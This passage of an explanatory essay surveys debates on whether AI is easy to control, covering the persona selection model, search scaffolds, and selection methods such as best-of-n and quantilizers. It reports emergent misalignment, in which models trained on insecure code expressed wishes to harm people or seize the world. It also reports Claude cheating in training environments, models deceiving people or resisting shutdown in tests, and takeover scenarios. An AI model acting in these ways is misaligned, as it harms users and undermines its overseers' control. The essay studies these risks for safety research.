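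Later that year, in *AI is easy to control*, Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They compare training an AI to raising a child. Parents can't adjust a child's brain directly, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and most children still grow up reasonably considerate. AI developers can read and change every connection in a network, reset its memory between experiments and repeat each test exactly. If crude methods work fairly well on children, far more precise ones should work better on AI. They also argue that training would tend to dismantle a secret plan to kill people, because the parts of the network used for the plan could do something more useful for the task.

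They also argue that human values are easy to learn, so an AI would acquire them before it was capable enough to destroy civilization. A critic objected that their examples show an AI learning to judge what is moral, not learning to care about it. The objection has some force for language models, because a base model has to understand fraudsters just as well as scrupulous people to predict both.

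### Doubts about upbringing and future training

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, rejects the comparison with upbringing. He thinks crediting parents for a child's kindness is almost as odd as crediting them for the child's four-chambered heart. He argues that evolution gave people innate social drives, perhaps equivalent to a few hundred lines of code, and that nobody knows what those lines are. In his view, training a model on people's ratings of its answers doesn't supply these drives, because the ratings capture adult preferences, such as which jokes people find funny, rather than the drive that gave them a sense of humour.

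Byrnes's larger complaint is that Pope and Belrose generalize from language models without acknowledging it. He expects the most powerful AI to keep learning as it works, like a brain. It could discover something important just by thinking, without any input for developers to control, and whatever it learned would put earlier test results in doubt. He finds many of the optimistic claims plausible for AI trained much like today's language models, but also many of the pessimistic ones. He adds that even if AI were easy to control, a takeover could still happen if someone, whether to win a war or just to see what would happen, deliberately built an AI that badly wanted some result.

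In a comment on Byrnes's essay, Belrose denied that the argument depends on language models. She thinks it holds wherever developers can adjust a network's internals directly, and that developers can include continued learning in their experiments. This may support the claim that AI is easy to control, but not the claim that AI will be human-like. Developers could directly adjust a network that had never processed human writing, but they would have no reason to expect it to make plans typical of humans.

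*AI is easy to control* also predicts that each controllable generation of AI will help control the next, even once AI far exceeds human ability. Another commenter accepts this if each generation can ensure the next is aligned, meaning that it really has the aims its developers intended. But developers might only manage to stop each generation from causing a catastrophe while they use its work, and a generation that behaved well only under supervision could not be trusted to supervise its successor.

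Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies more directly on human-likeness in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He is responding to the argument that an AI trained on many tasks will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and so will seek power everywhere. He thinks this assumes that a model has one narrow goal and chooses actions purely by their consequences for that goal. In his company's experience, models are psychologically much messier, because they inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from pretraining. Post-training mostly selects among these motivations. It can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it needn't work out the means from the goal alone. In the shop, that would mean training the model on honest ways to raise profit as well as on the profit figure.

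### One character out of many

Amodei mentions the hypothesis that the mechanisms that drive Claude may have originated as ways of simulating characters in text, which would explain much of this. The next month, three Anthropic researchers set it out in detail in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). Predicting a story or an online argument requires a model of the people in it, so they argue that the network learns in pretraining to simulate a great many *personas*, characters with their own traits and aims. These include real people, fictional ones and the robots of science fiction. Post-training then refines one of them, the helpful "Assistant" that answers users. On this view, the network is like an author and the Assistant is like a character in its story, and one can predict most of what an AI assistant does from the character's personality.

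Much of the evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. The models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although nothing in the new training data mentioned either. According to the persona selection model, someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably not a kind and competent assistant, so the training shifts the Assistant toward characters who would do that.

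A strict version of the theory treats each training example as evidence about the character. If an example pairs prompt $x$ with answer $y$, the probability of character $c$ becomes

$$P(c\mid x,y)=\frac{P(c)\,p(y\mid x,c)}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,p(y\mid x,c')}$$

Suppose the Assistant is helpful with probability 99% and malicious with probability 1%. When a user asks for ordinary code, the helpful character writes insecure code once in 1,000 requests and the malicious one does so half the time. One insecure example raises the probability of the malicious character to 83%, and a second raises it to 99.96%. A real network changes much more gradually, but the direction would be the same.

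Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security. Both characters would write it about equally often, so the example is no evidence of which one is answering, and the probability of the malicious character stays at 1%. As predicted, when researchers kept the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

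Something similar happened in training environments that Anthropic actually uses. Amodei recounts that Claude was told not to cheat in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, apparently concluded that it must be a "bad person", and became destructive in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling Claude that it should cheat whenever it could because this would help them understand the environments, so cheating no longer conflicted with being good.

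Researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then gave the number of US states as 38. A nineteenth-century character would account for both. Emergent misalignment has a simpler possible explanation, that the network learns a general tendency to do harm, but this doesn't fit the bird experiment. Old bird names aren't harmful, and a general tendency to do harm is unlikely to make a model give an outdated number of states.

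Evidence also comes from inside the networks. Researchers can divide a network's activity into *features*, patterns that each tend to correspond to a concept. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature in versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the feature and better when they suppressed it. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text. Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction of activity that marks how Assistant-like a model is being. It already existed in the base models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

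Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make the theory look better than it is. The theory can also explain away some failures. When a model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" or contradicts itself about 3 + 5, they suggest that the author is failing to write the character well. That explanation is reasonable for a spelling mistake, but if it applied to every inhuman act, no behaviour could refute the theory.

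### Whether anything else is pursuing goals

Even if the Assistant is a decent character, something else in the network might have its own goals. Marks and colleagues leave this open and describe several possibilities. In one, the network is a *shoggoth*, a tentacled monster from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask. It plays the character for its own inscrutable reasons and could stop in an unfamiliar situation. In the opposite picture, the network is like an operating system that runs the character. Only the character has goals, though the system might filter the output, for example to block sexual content.

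The *router* lies between these. It is a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. Suppose developers train a model to know current affairs but deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play a liar. Or it might usually play Alice, who knows everything up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob says he doesn't know, so the user is deceived even though no character has lied. Similarly, if developers train a model to keep users engaged, a router could switch characters whenever a user seems bored, even if no character cares about engagement.

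The router picture is the hardest to reconcile with the view that models produce human-typical plans. Each reply would be one an ordinary person might give, but the router would select among characters based on results. A shop assistant who is frank with one customer and flattering with the next, depending on what sells, is behaving strategically even if each conversation sounds sincere. Marks and colleagues expect a router to be crude, with a goal that is easy to guess from the model's training.

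They give two reasons why the character might account for nearly everything. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has, although researchers disagree about how far this is true. Second, a network that can already simulate goal-directed people can easily use that ability to meet the demands of post-training, so gradient descent should tend to reuse it before it builds a new kind of agent. Evolution similarly turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers. But reinforcement learning can also build an agent from scratch, as it did with programs that learned Go and chess entirely from their own games and had no human characters to reuse.

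The available experiments don't settle the matter. When Claude Opus 4.6 receives a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continues the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model would. A shoggoth with strong goals would presumably pursue them even without chat formatting. However, Anthropic also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promised to flip a coin, with heads meaning a probability puzzle and tails a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such prompts, the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

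So the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant wasn't writing. This rules out the idea that the trained network is still purely a predictor, since the odds of a fair coin don't depend on what the result would do to the water supply. The network may have preferences of its own, or the character's traits may just carry over into other text. Either way, the preference was humane. Marks and colleagues say their theory did not seem to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they are unsure whether this will last.

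### Familiar motives and extreme plans

If the theory is right, dangerous behaviour should come from familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. That would make it easier for researchers to find, but wouldn't guarantee that it is moderate. An assistant's plans average over the characters it might be playing, just as a base model's answers average over the people who might have written the text.

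Suppose only the malicious character would ever sabotage a customer's computer, and would do so one time in ten. If the model has a 1% chance of imitating that character, it sabotages one computer in 1,000. After the single insecure example, it sabotages about one in 12. The rate rises because the model is now more likely to be imitating the malicious character, not because it has compared outcomes.

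Amodei accepts that this could go very badly. Models are trained on many stories in which AI rebels against humanity, and might come to expect themselves to do the same. They might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves extermination for eating animals. They might become paranoid or violent, or enjoy being power-hungry, as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything they might achieve as one. In each case, the AI could be extremely destructive without having calculated that destruction served another goal.

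Stories about AI in the training data seem to affect how a model behaves. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of AI behaving badly to the pretraining data made the resulting assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of AI behaving well made it behave better. This is why Marks and colleagues want to give AIs better role models. Some of the traits they want, including comfort with being switched off and the ability to work with many copies of oneself, are rare in people, so an AI that resembled people perfectly would lack them.

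A common human motive can also do more damage in an AI than in a person. Many people resent their employer, but one resentful clerk can do only limited harm. Amodei imagines a "country" of 50 million AI workers, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner and many times faster than a person. He points out that people vary enormously, whereas AI systems share much of their training and so may go wrong together.

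Suppose a company hires a million people, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being a crook. It will have about 1,000 crooks and 999,000 colleagues who might catch them. Now suppose it instead runs a million copies of one model, and training had a one in 1,000 chance of giving that model a crooked character. The expected number of crooks is still 1,000, but the company will have either none or a million. Real copies would vary somewhat with their instructions and circumstances, so the outcome would be less extreme. Still, people stay moderate partly because other people keep them in check, and a population of copies could lack that check.

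### Many goals instead of one

Yudkowsky objects that Amodei has misdescribed the pessimists. He says their argument never required an AI with a single obsession, and that they used the example of an AI that wants paperclips only because one goal is easier to explain than a hundred. Suppose an AI can always get slightly more of something it wants by using more matter and energy. If it is powerful enough and chooses whatever gives the highest total, it will leave nothing unused, whether it wants only paperclips or a hundred different things. People would be safe only if their welfare counted for enough in the total.

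This answers one half of Amodei's objection. The other half was that models don't choose actions purely by their consequences, and Yudkowsky's reply assumes that a superintelligence would. How an AI chooses matters much more than how many goals it has. A shop AI that ranks every possible plan by a weighted sum of forty goals may well relabel the expired meat, while one that cares only about profit but considers only what shopkeepers normally do probably won't.

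In an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a recent version of the pessimistic argument, from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect training to produce a tangle of strange drives, at least one of which can never be fully satisfied. Carlsmith is less sure that the drives will be so strange. When models have deceived people or resisted shutdown in tests, their reasons have mostly been recognisable, such as finishing a task or protecting an ideal their developers had taught them. But he thinks quite alien motives are plausible, and he asks whether they would be fatal.

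He argues that they needn't be, because developers only need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, not one whose long-term goals they would trust with the whole future. The AI's reasons for refusing can be strange as long as it refuses in the situations it actually meets. An image classifier can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do, and still be reliable enough to use.

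One open-ended desire also isn't enough to make an AI attempt a takeover. According to Carlsmith, the decision depends on how much the AI wants the power, how content it is with its ordinary options, how much it dislikes the methods a takeover would require, and how much it fears failing. Yudkowsky and Soares can ignore the last three only if taking over is extremely easy. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor assumption for AI of intermediate ability, particularly if developers limit what it can do.

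The refusals Carlsmith has in mind depend on the action itself rather than its results. An AI with a rule against lying, for example, won't tell one lie now even to prevent itself from telling five later. Many human scruples work like this, so human data may help to teach them. Carlsmith also agrees that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. He thinks relying on the refusals of an alien AI smarter than people might work, but would be extremely dangerous.

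Making the AI more human wouldn't remove the central difficulty, which he calls the "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI that pursues a distant goal will tend to find a plan that its prohibitions don't quite cover. This applies even to an AI with ideal human virtues if it has enough routes to its goal. Suppose the shop's AI will never lie but is told to raise profit. It could have the expired meat cut up and repackaged, then truthfully label it "packed today".

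## How chain of thought, tree search and scaffolds turn heuristics into planners

An AI is likely to come up with something like repackaging the expired meat only if some part of it considers many ways to reach its goal. Experiments on single passes through a language model have found little of this, mostly a few words planned in advance. But a system can plan much better than any of its parts. A chess program can't win using only the rule that a knight is badly placed at the edge of the board, but it can beat a strong player by applying a few hundred such rules to millions of positions.

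Some people who like shard theory also raise this composition objection. According to an early account of the theory, most shards optimize only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. In *ricraz's shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the interesting part is the spectrum from heuristic to agent, along which simple heuristics may combine into agents that pursue goals by choosing actions for their consequences. Developers of language models can combine heuristics in several ways, the simplest of which is to let the model write more before it answers.

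### Writing as extra computation

A network with 60 layers can do at most 60 layers of work in sequence before it produces a token, however hard the question. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but it can't use results from later layers. Suppose someone asks how much milk a shop will have after a year, when each week's spoilage depends on the stock left over from the week before. The network can't calculate week 30 until it has calculated week 29, and a long enough series of weeks will require more sequential steps than the layers can do in one pass.

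In *chain of thought*, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. After it writes "week 1: 40 litres left", the program feeds that text back in, so the first layer can use a result from the last. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) compares each written token to a recurrent state, a memory that a network repeatedly reads and updates. With 500 tokens of intermediate steps, a 60-layer model can do up to 30,000 layers of work in sequence.

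According to the same paper, a chain of thought adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but it adds real power on sequential problems if it grows in proportion to the input. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports a stronger result. Given a suitable program in its prompt, a transformer of fixed size can in principle carry out any computation if it writes a number of tokens proportional to the computation's running time.

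Experimental results fit the theory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school maths problems when it wrote out its steps, but only 5.2% when researchers trained it to answer directly. The success rate of Codex, an early code-writing model, fell by between half and two thirds with each extra operation in a chain. In the paper's own tests, written steps helped only on inherently sequential problems.

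In *Reasoning about Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) proved that, in an idealised model, the number of reasoning tokens needed for three simple tasks grows at least in proportion to the size of the input. One of the tasks, deciding whether any route connects one point in a network to another, is a very basic form of planning. The leading models they tested used roughly that many tokens and failed when limited to fewer.

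It is therefore hard to judge what a model can plan over several pages from its limits within a single pass. A network that looks ahead only a few words can still write down a plan, list its likely results, spot a problem and start again.

### A search written out as text

A chain of thought becomes a search when the text compares alternatives before choosing, rather than just listing steps as a recipe does. Ordinary writing shows this comparison fairly rarely, because people tend to publish the solution and leave out the dead ends. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) suspected that this was one reason language models planned badly, so they trained a small model on dead ends as well as solutions.

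The researchers used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. To get 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, one can add 74 and 24 to make 98, add 36 and 44 to make 80, and subtract 80 from 98. One model was trained on 500,000 solutions like this, containing only the steps that lead to the answer. The other was trained on the complete working of simple search programs on the same number of problems, though the programs found an answer to only 57% of them.

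In one such record, the program lists five possible first moves. It tries 74 − 44 = 30, which leaves 24, 36 and 30, and notes that 36 − 24 = 12 would leave 30 and 12. It then explores the other four first moves before returning to the position with 30 and 12, where 30 − 12 gives 18. The text includes each position, each jump back and each check against the target, but not the rules of thumb for choosing which positions to explore, which the model had to learn from the examples.

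The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new problems, while the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%, even though the search training data contained far fewer correct answers. The search-trained model made about two arithmetic errors per attempt but still often recovered. It didn't seem to copy any one of the 12 search methods in its training data. After further training on its own successful attempts, it solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the 12 methods had solved.

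This model searches by any reasonable definition, even though it was trained only to predict the next token. It also learned by imitation, but from programs rather than people. Countdown is a favourable case because anyone can check whether a number equals the target, such as 18. A model that searched for a good business plan in the same way would need another way to tell when to stop.

### One network as proposer and evaluator

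Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, left the model alone and put the search in a program around it. They tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on the Game of 24, where a player must make 24 from four numbers. The program repeats a short loop:

1. It asks GPT-4 to propose possible next steps. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one is 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10.
2. It asks GPT-4 three times whether each resulting position will surely, maybe or impossibly lead to 24.
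3. It keeps the five best positions and discards the rest.
4. It expands those five in the same way. From 4, 4 and 10, the step 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, which multiply to 24.

With an ordinary chain of thought, GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 fairly hard puzzles. When a program ran it in a search loop and kept several positions at each step, it solved 74%, or 45% if the program kept only one. About 60% of the ordinary attempts had gone wrong after the first step, and GPT-4 had no procedure for going back. The loop used GPT-4's ability to recognise a hopeless position, which the single chain mostly didn't use.

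The gain took a lot of computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts it at about 280 calls to the model per puzzle, four for each of about 70 positions. But extra attempts alone didn't do as well. When the researchers sampled 100 separate chains of thought per puzzle and counted a puzzle as solved if any of them was right, the success rate was 49%. If each attempt had a 4% chance of success on every puzzle, 100 attempts would have solved 98% of them. So for many puzzles the right answer must have been far rarer than 4% in GPT-4's output, and the search solved some of these puzzles by discarding bad beginnings early.

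This is the composition objection in its simplest form. GPT-4 made every proposal and every judgment without retraining or new skills. Newer models do much of this inside their chain of thought, so the program is now mostly of historical interest.

For tasks without a right answer, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare several candidates and vote for the most promising. GPT-4 learned to judge plans largely from human writing, so human data shapes both the candidates and the choice among them.

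### How AlphaGo's search reached move 37

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of AlphaGo that used one network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions. The proposer was trained on 30 million positions from games between strong human players, and it predicted their moves 57% of the time. The evaluator was trained to predict the winner, using 30 million positions from games AlphaGo had played against itself. AlphaGo combined the two networks using *Monte Carlo tree search*.

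The search runs thousands of simulations before each move. Each one goes down the tree of possible moves to a new position. There, AlphaGo averages the evaluator's score with the result of a quick playout to the end of the game. It then uses this score to update the averages for all the moves that led to the position. At every point on the way down, the simulation picks the move with the highest value of

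$$Q_a+c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the average score of move $a$ so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. $P_a$ is the probability the proposer assigned to the move, $n_a$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $N$ is the number that have tried any move from the same position. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term, and Silver and colleagues set it to 5. The second term is a bonus for moves that people would probably play, and it shrinks as the search tries them. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move that the most simulations have tried.

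To see how a search could choose a move as unlikely as move 37, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance by Google's estimate, suppose only two moves are possible. The familiar one always scores 0.1, which means a 55% chance of winning. The strange one would score 0.3, or 65%, but the search counts it as 0 until it tries it. The wait before the first try depends on the proposer:

| Proposer's probability for the strange move | Simulations before the search first tries it |
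|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 58,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 40 billion |

In the middle case, after its first try, the strange move gets every simulation for a long time because its score is higher. After about 58,000 more simulations, it has overtaken the familiar move, and AlphaGo would play it. AlphaGo's real search was more complicated, but it followed the same rule. The move's low human probability delayed it but did not count against it once the search had measured how well it scored.

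So a human-like proposer protects fairly well against extreme strategies when the search is small. A search of a few thousand steps would almost never consider a harmful plan that people would think of once in ten million attempts. The protection weakens as computing power grows, although if a plan is ten times rarer, the search can take up to a hundred times longer to reach it. The protection is stronger in a program like Tree of Thoughts, which considers only the steps the model proposes.

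AlphaGo's developers used reinforcement learning to train another version of the human-trained proposer, and it beat the original in more than 80% of games. They still used the human-trained proposer in the search, where it worked better. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. On its own, the human-trained proposer had a rating of 1517. With the evaluator, the playouts and the search, AlphaGo reached 2890. With a gap that large, the stronger side should win more than 99.9% of games.

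Hassabis traces several later systems to this approach. AlphaProof, which combined language models with the reinforcement learning and search of AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, helped win a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode, which Hassabis says drew on AlphaGo, reached gold. AlphaEvolve, which searches through computer programs, found a new way to multiply matrices. These systems also had a lot of specialised training, so their results don't show how much the search contributed, but they show that the combination works well beyond board games, at least where a proof or a program can be checked automatically.

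### An agent that searches without a search component

Most scaffolds are less orderly than AlphaGo's tree search. Suppose an agent runs the grocery shop for a year. Every Monday, the scaffold prompts the model for a plan, giving it the goal and a file of notes. The model suggests closing an hour later, and the scaffold makes the change through the shop's software. On Sunday, the scaffold reads the week's takings and adds "closing at nine, profit up £40" to the file. The following Monday, the model gets the longer file, with an instruction to keep what worked, drop what didn't and try something new.

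The system searches through ways to run a shop, although no part of it is a search algorithm. Each week the model answers one question, much as a consultant might. Over the year the system tries 52 changes, judges each by the shop's takings, and follows its instruction to keep what worked. The search is hard to see because it is spread over the model, the notes file and a year of trading.

Such a search can reach an extreme plan through a series of ordinary steps. A shop might start by adding a half-price shelf for food on its last day. Later it makes the date labels smaller, then moves the shelf to a dimmer corner, and then stops removing yesterday's stock first thing in the morning. If a fifth of shopkeepers in that position would make each change, only about one in ten million would make ten in a row.

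That number is less alarming than it looks, because almost any particular series of ten decisions, harmless or not, is about that rare. Businesses run by people drift like this too, but the agent chooses its path differently. A shopkeeper's sense of decency influences every step, whereas the model's learned version of that sense affects what it suggests, and the agent then selects which suggestions to keep by the revenue they bring in.

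### Readable steps or a dangerous choice

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers agents built from language models an unusually safe route to powerful AI. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he gives the example of AutoGPT, an early scaffold. Such a system takes steps that a person who understood the goal would rate highly, so the model's guess about what people would do affects every step. Nobody has to reduce the goal to a numerical score that the system could exploit. Christiano thought that even the models of 2023 would avoid a subplan that people found unacceptable.

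Christiano also argues that a good scaffold lets developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which are less likely to deceive them. Breaking a task into parts that people understand makes it easier to see what the system is doing and gives people more places to intervene. He contrasts this with training a whole system end to end on its results. He also excludes systems in which each call to the model is just one step in a larger computation that nobody can follow.

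A year earlier, an essayist writing as Veedrac had argued the opposite in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. The essay tells a story about a model that is about as far from an agent as a capable system can be. It has no wants or memory, and each pass through the network is equivalent to perhaps ten seconds of human thought. When a user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts it for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs all the code.

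The user doesn't run it. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened otherwise. Some of the calls produce programs to fix the effort's poor coordination. Those programs start others, spread across the available computers and begin to record one another's results. The best-organised branch shuts down the rest. The result is a ruthless optimizer of paperclips, although the model never wanted anything and became no smarter. Veedrac argues that the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, because this puts dangerous plans within reach, and that agents are just an effective way of carrying them out.

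One commenter complained that the essay reads more like a story than an argument, and the complaint is partly fair. The program as first written runs every idea on its list without comparing them. Selection begins only when the branches start to judge and replace one another, and the essay describes that step without showing that it is likely. But developers have since built such loops on purpose, often with a test or score included, so the model no longer has to invent one.

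Another commenter objected that most highly optimized results are harmless, such as the length of a plank measured to the nearest atom. Veedrac replied that measuring a plank leaves little room for anything clever, but when the request is for as many paperclips as possible, the candidates include almost anything a computer program can cause to happen.

Christiano's and Veedrac's arguments are about different systems. Christiano's system uses a model of human approval to judge each step and considers few alternatives, while Veedrac's compares thousands of alternatives by paperclip count. Both could use the same language model to propose the alternatives, so which argument applies to a real agent depends mostly on who supplies the evaluator and how many alternatives the agent compares.

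In the earlier example, the base model suggested relabelling expired meat once in a thousand plans. A list of three plans would include it about 0.3% of the time, and a list of a thousand about 63% of the time. Selecting the plan with the highest forecast profit would pick relabelling whenever it is on the list. If the model instead selects a plan by judging which one a decent owner would approve, it will nearly always reject relabelling. But the model can misjudge, and a list of a thousand plans gives it many more chances to do so than a list of three.

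The number of candidates also affects how much people can supervise, since an owner who can read three plans a week carefully can't read a thousand. Christiano's case depends on people being able to follow the steps, and the theory of serial computation partly supports it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues that long sequential reasoning has to pass through the written text, because the network can do only so much between one token and the next. But *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) warns that a chain can leave a gap between two steps that only further sequential work would fill. A reviewer who quickly checks each step can't judge such a gap without redoing that work.

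Christiano's argument was also about how developers would build agents, and their methods have partly changed. The cheating that Amodei describes at Anthropic arose when developers trained a model on results, the approach Christiano had contrasted with agents made of readable steps. This means that many of today's agents only partly fit his description of such agents, though it doesn't refute his view of them. A scaffold may still prompt for one sensible step at a time while the model inside it has learned from millions of scored attempts which steps tend to score well.

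## How far selection moves plans away from what people would do

When a system selects plans by their scores, the chance that it picks one people would rarely choose depends on how many plans it compares. In *best-of-n sampling*, the simplest method, a program draws $n$ plans from the base distribution, scores them and keeps the best. If a plan with base probability $p$ would outscore all the others, the program picks it whenever it turns up at least once. The probability of that is

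$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Plans drawn | Chance of finding a 1-in-10,000 plan | Chance of finding a 1-in-10-million plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 9.5% |

Ten thousand draws would probably turn up a move as rare as AlphaGo's move 37, but almost never the once-in-ten-million nasty plan.

The number of draws also limits the damage a bad evaluator can do. In $n$ draws, a plan with probability $p$ turns up $np$ times on average, and the program can only keep a plan that turned up. Best-of-n therefore can't make any plan more than $n$ times as likely as it was in a single draw, however much the evaluator overrates it.

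Researchers usually measure how far a system has moved from its base distribution by the *KL divergence*. For a base distribution $\pi_0$ and a new distribution $\pi$ over plans $y$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The fraction is how many times more likely a plan has become, and the formula averages the logarithm of that fraction over the plans the new system produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If every plan a system produces is 1,000 times as likely as before, the system has moved 6.9 nats.

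Many papers give the divergence for best-of-n as exactly $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 8.2 nats for 10,000 draws. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is only an upper limit. For example, if there are only two possible answers and they are equally likely, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats.

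In another of their examples, the best of five answers has a base probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. As $n$ grows, the divergence levels off at about 1.4 nats while selection nearly always picks the second-best answer. It climbs toward 9.2 only as $n$ approaches 10,000 and the best answer starts to appear. Someone who tested the system with 100 draws would see a small, stable divergence and have no warning of what would happen with 10,000.

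### Picking from the top of a human-like list

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, which she presented at a 2016 workshop, is a design for safer AI based on this kind of ceiling. It ranks the plans in a base distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so expected harm is at most $1/q$ times as high. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, suggests weighting actions in the base distribution by how likely a person would be to take them.

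Suppose one human-like plan in a million would cause a disaster, and the evaluator mistakenly ranks it first. A system that always took the top-ranked plan would cause the disaster every time. A quantilizer with $q=0.001$ would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so on each use. Over 1,000 uses, the quantilizer would have a 63% chance of causing at least one disaster, compared with 0.1% for imitating people.

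One objection to any AI that settles for good enough is that it might build a maximizer to do the job. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would rarely do this if people rarely would. The reply is sound, but a quantilizer's safety depends heavily on the base distribution. If ordinary actions already carry serious risks, a quantilizer can multiply those risks.

Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee is useful when the score overlooks harms, but not when it could also overlook unlimited benefits. In the second case, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

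Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. One score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learning agent leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations did better than reinforcement learning on all three tasks. The quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Small samples may partly explain the worse results, since the top tenth of the demonstrations for one task, a pinball game, was only 38 games.

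The ceiling applies to brilliant plans as well as terrible ones. A quantilizer with $q=0.001$ would play a move that people make once in 10,000 times at most a tenth of the time. If only one researcher in a billion would think of a cure for cancer, a quantilizer could choose that cure reliably only with $q$ near one in a billion. Its guarantee would then allow a billion times the usual harm. Quantilizers therefore offer little protection on tasks that nobody can yet do, and are better suited to tasks that capable people sometimes do well.

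### Twenty ordinary choices

The ceiling grows very quickly when a system selects at each step of a plan. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions in a row, and each time picks at random from the better-scoring half of the things a person might do. Every choice is quite ordinary. But each one doubles the probability of whatever survives, so a complete plan can become

$$2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$$

times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The one-in-a-million disaster could become almost certain, if its next step always fell in the better half and the agent had no other choice there. The shop that hid its old stock in ten small steps had drifted in a similar way. People also prefer their better ideas, but the base distribution already reflects that, and the factor of a million comes on top of it.

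To hold the factor for the whole plan to 1,000, the agent could rule out only about the worst 29% of options at each of the 20 steps, or the worst 12% if the plan had 52 weekly decisions. That is very weak selection, and a developer who wanted a profitable shop would be tempted to select much more strongly.

Average divergence can hide how much more likely selection makes particular plans. If the agent draws two options at each of 20 steps and keeps the better one, a result from Beirami and colleagues limits the total divergence to 20 times 0.19, or 3.9 nats. A plan whose every step beats nearly all its alternatives still becomes about a million times as likely, compared with the factor of about 50 that 3.9 nats would suggest.

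Whether compounding matters depends on how harm arises. If the 20 decisions are independent and the total harm is the sum of their individual harms, choosing from the better half at most doubles the total. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions on a similar assumption, treating the unknown harm as a penalty within the reward. But some harms depend on the combination of decisions. A smaller date label, a dim corner and a slow morning check are each nearly harmless, but together they can lead to a customer being poisoned.

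### What a KL penalty does

Developers can also build the selection into the model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then aims to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

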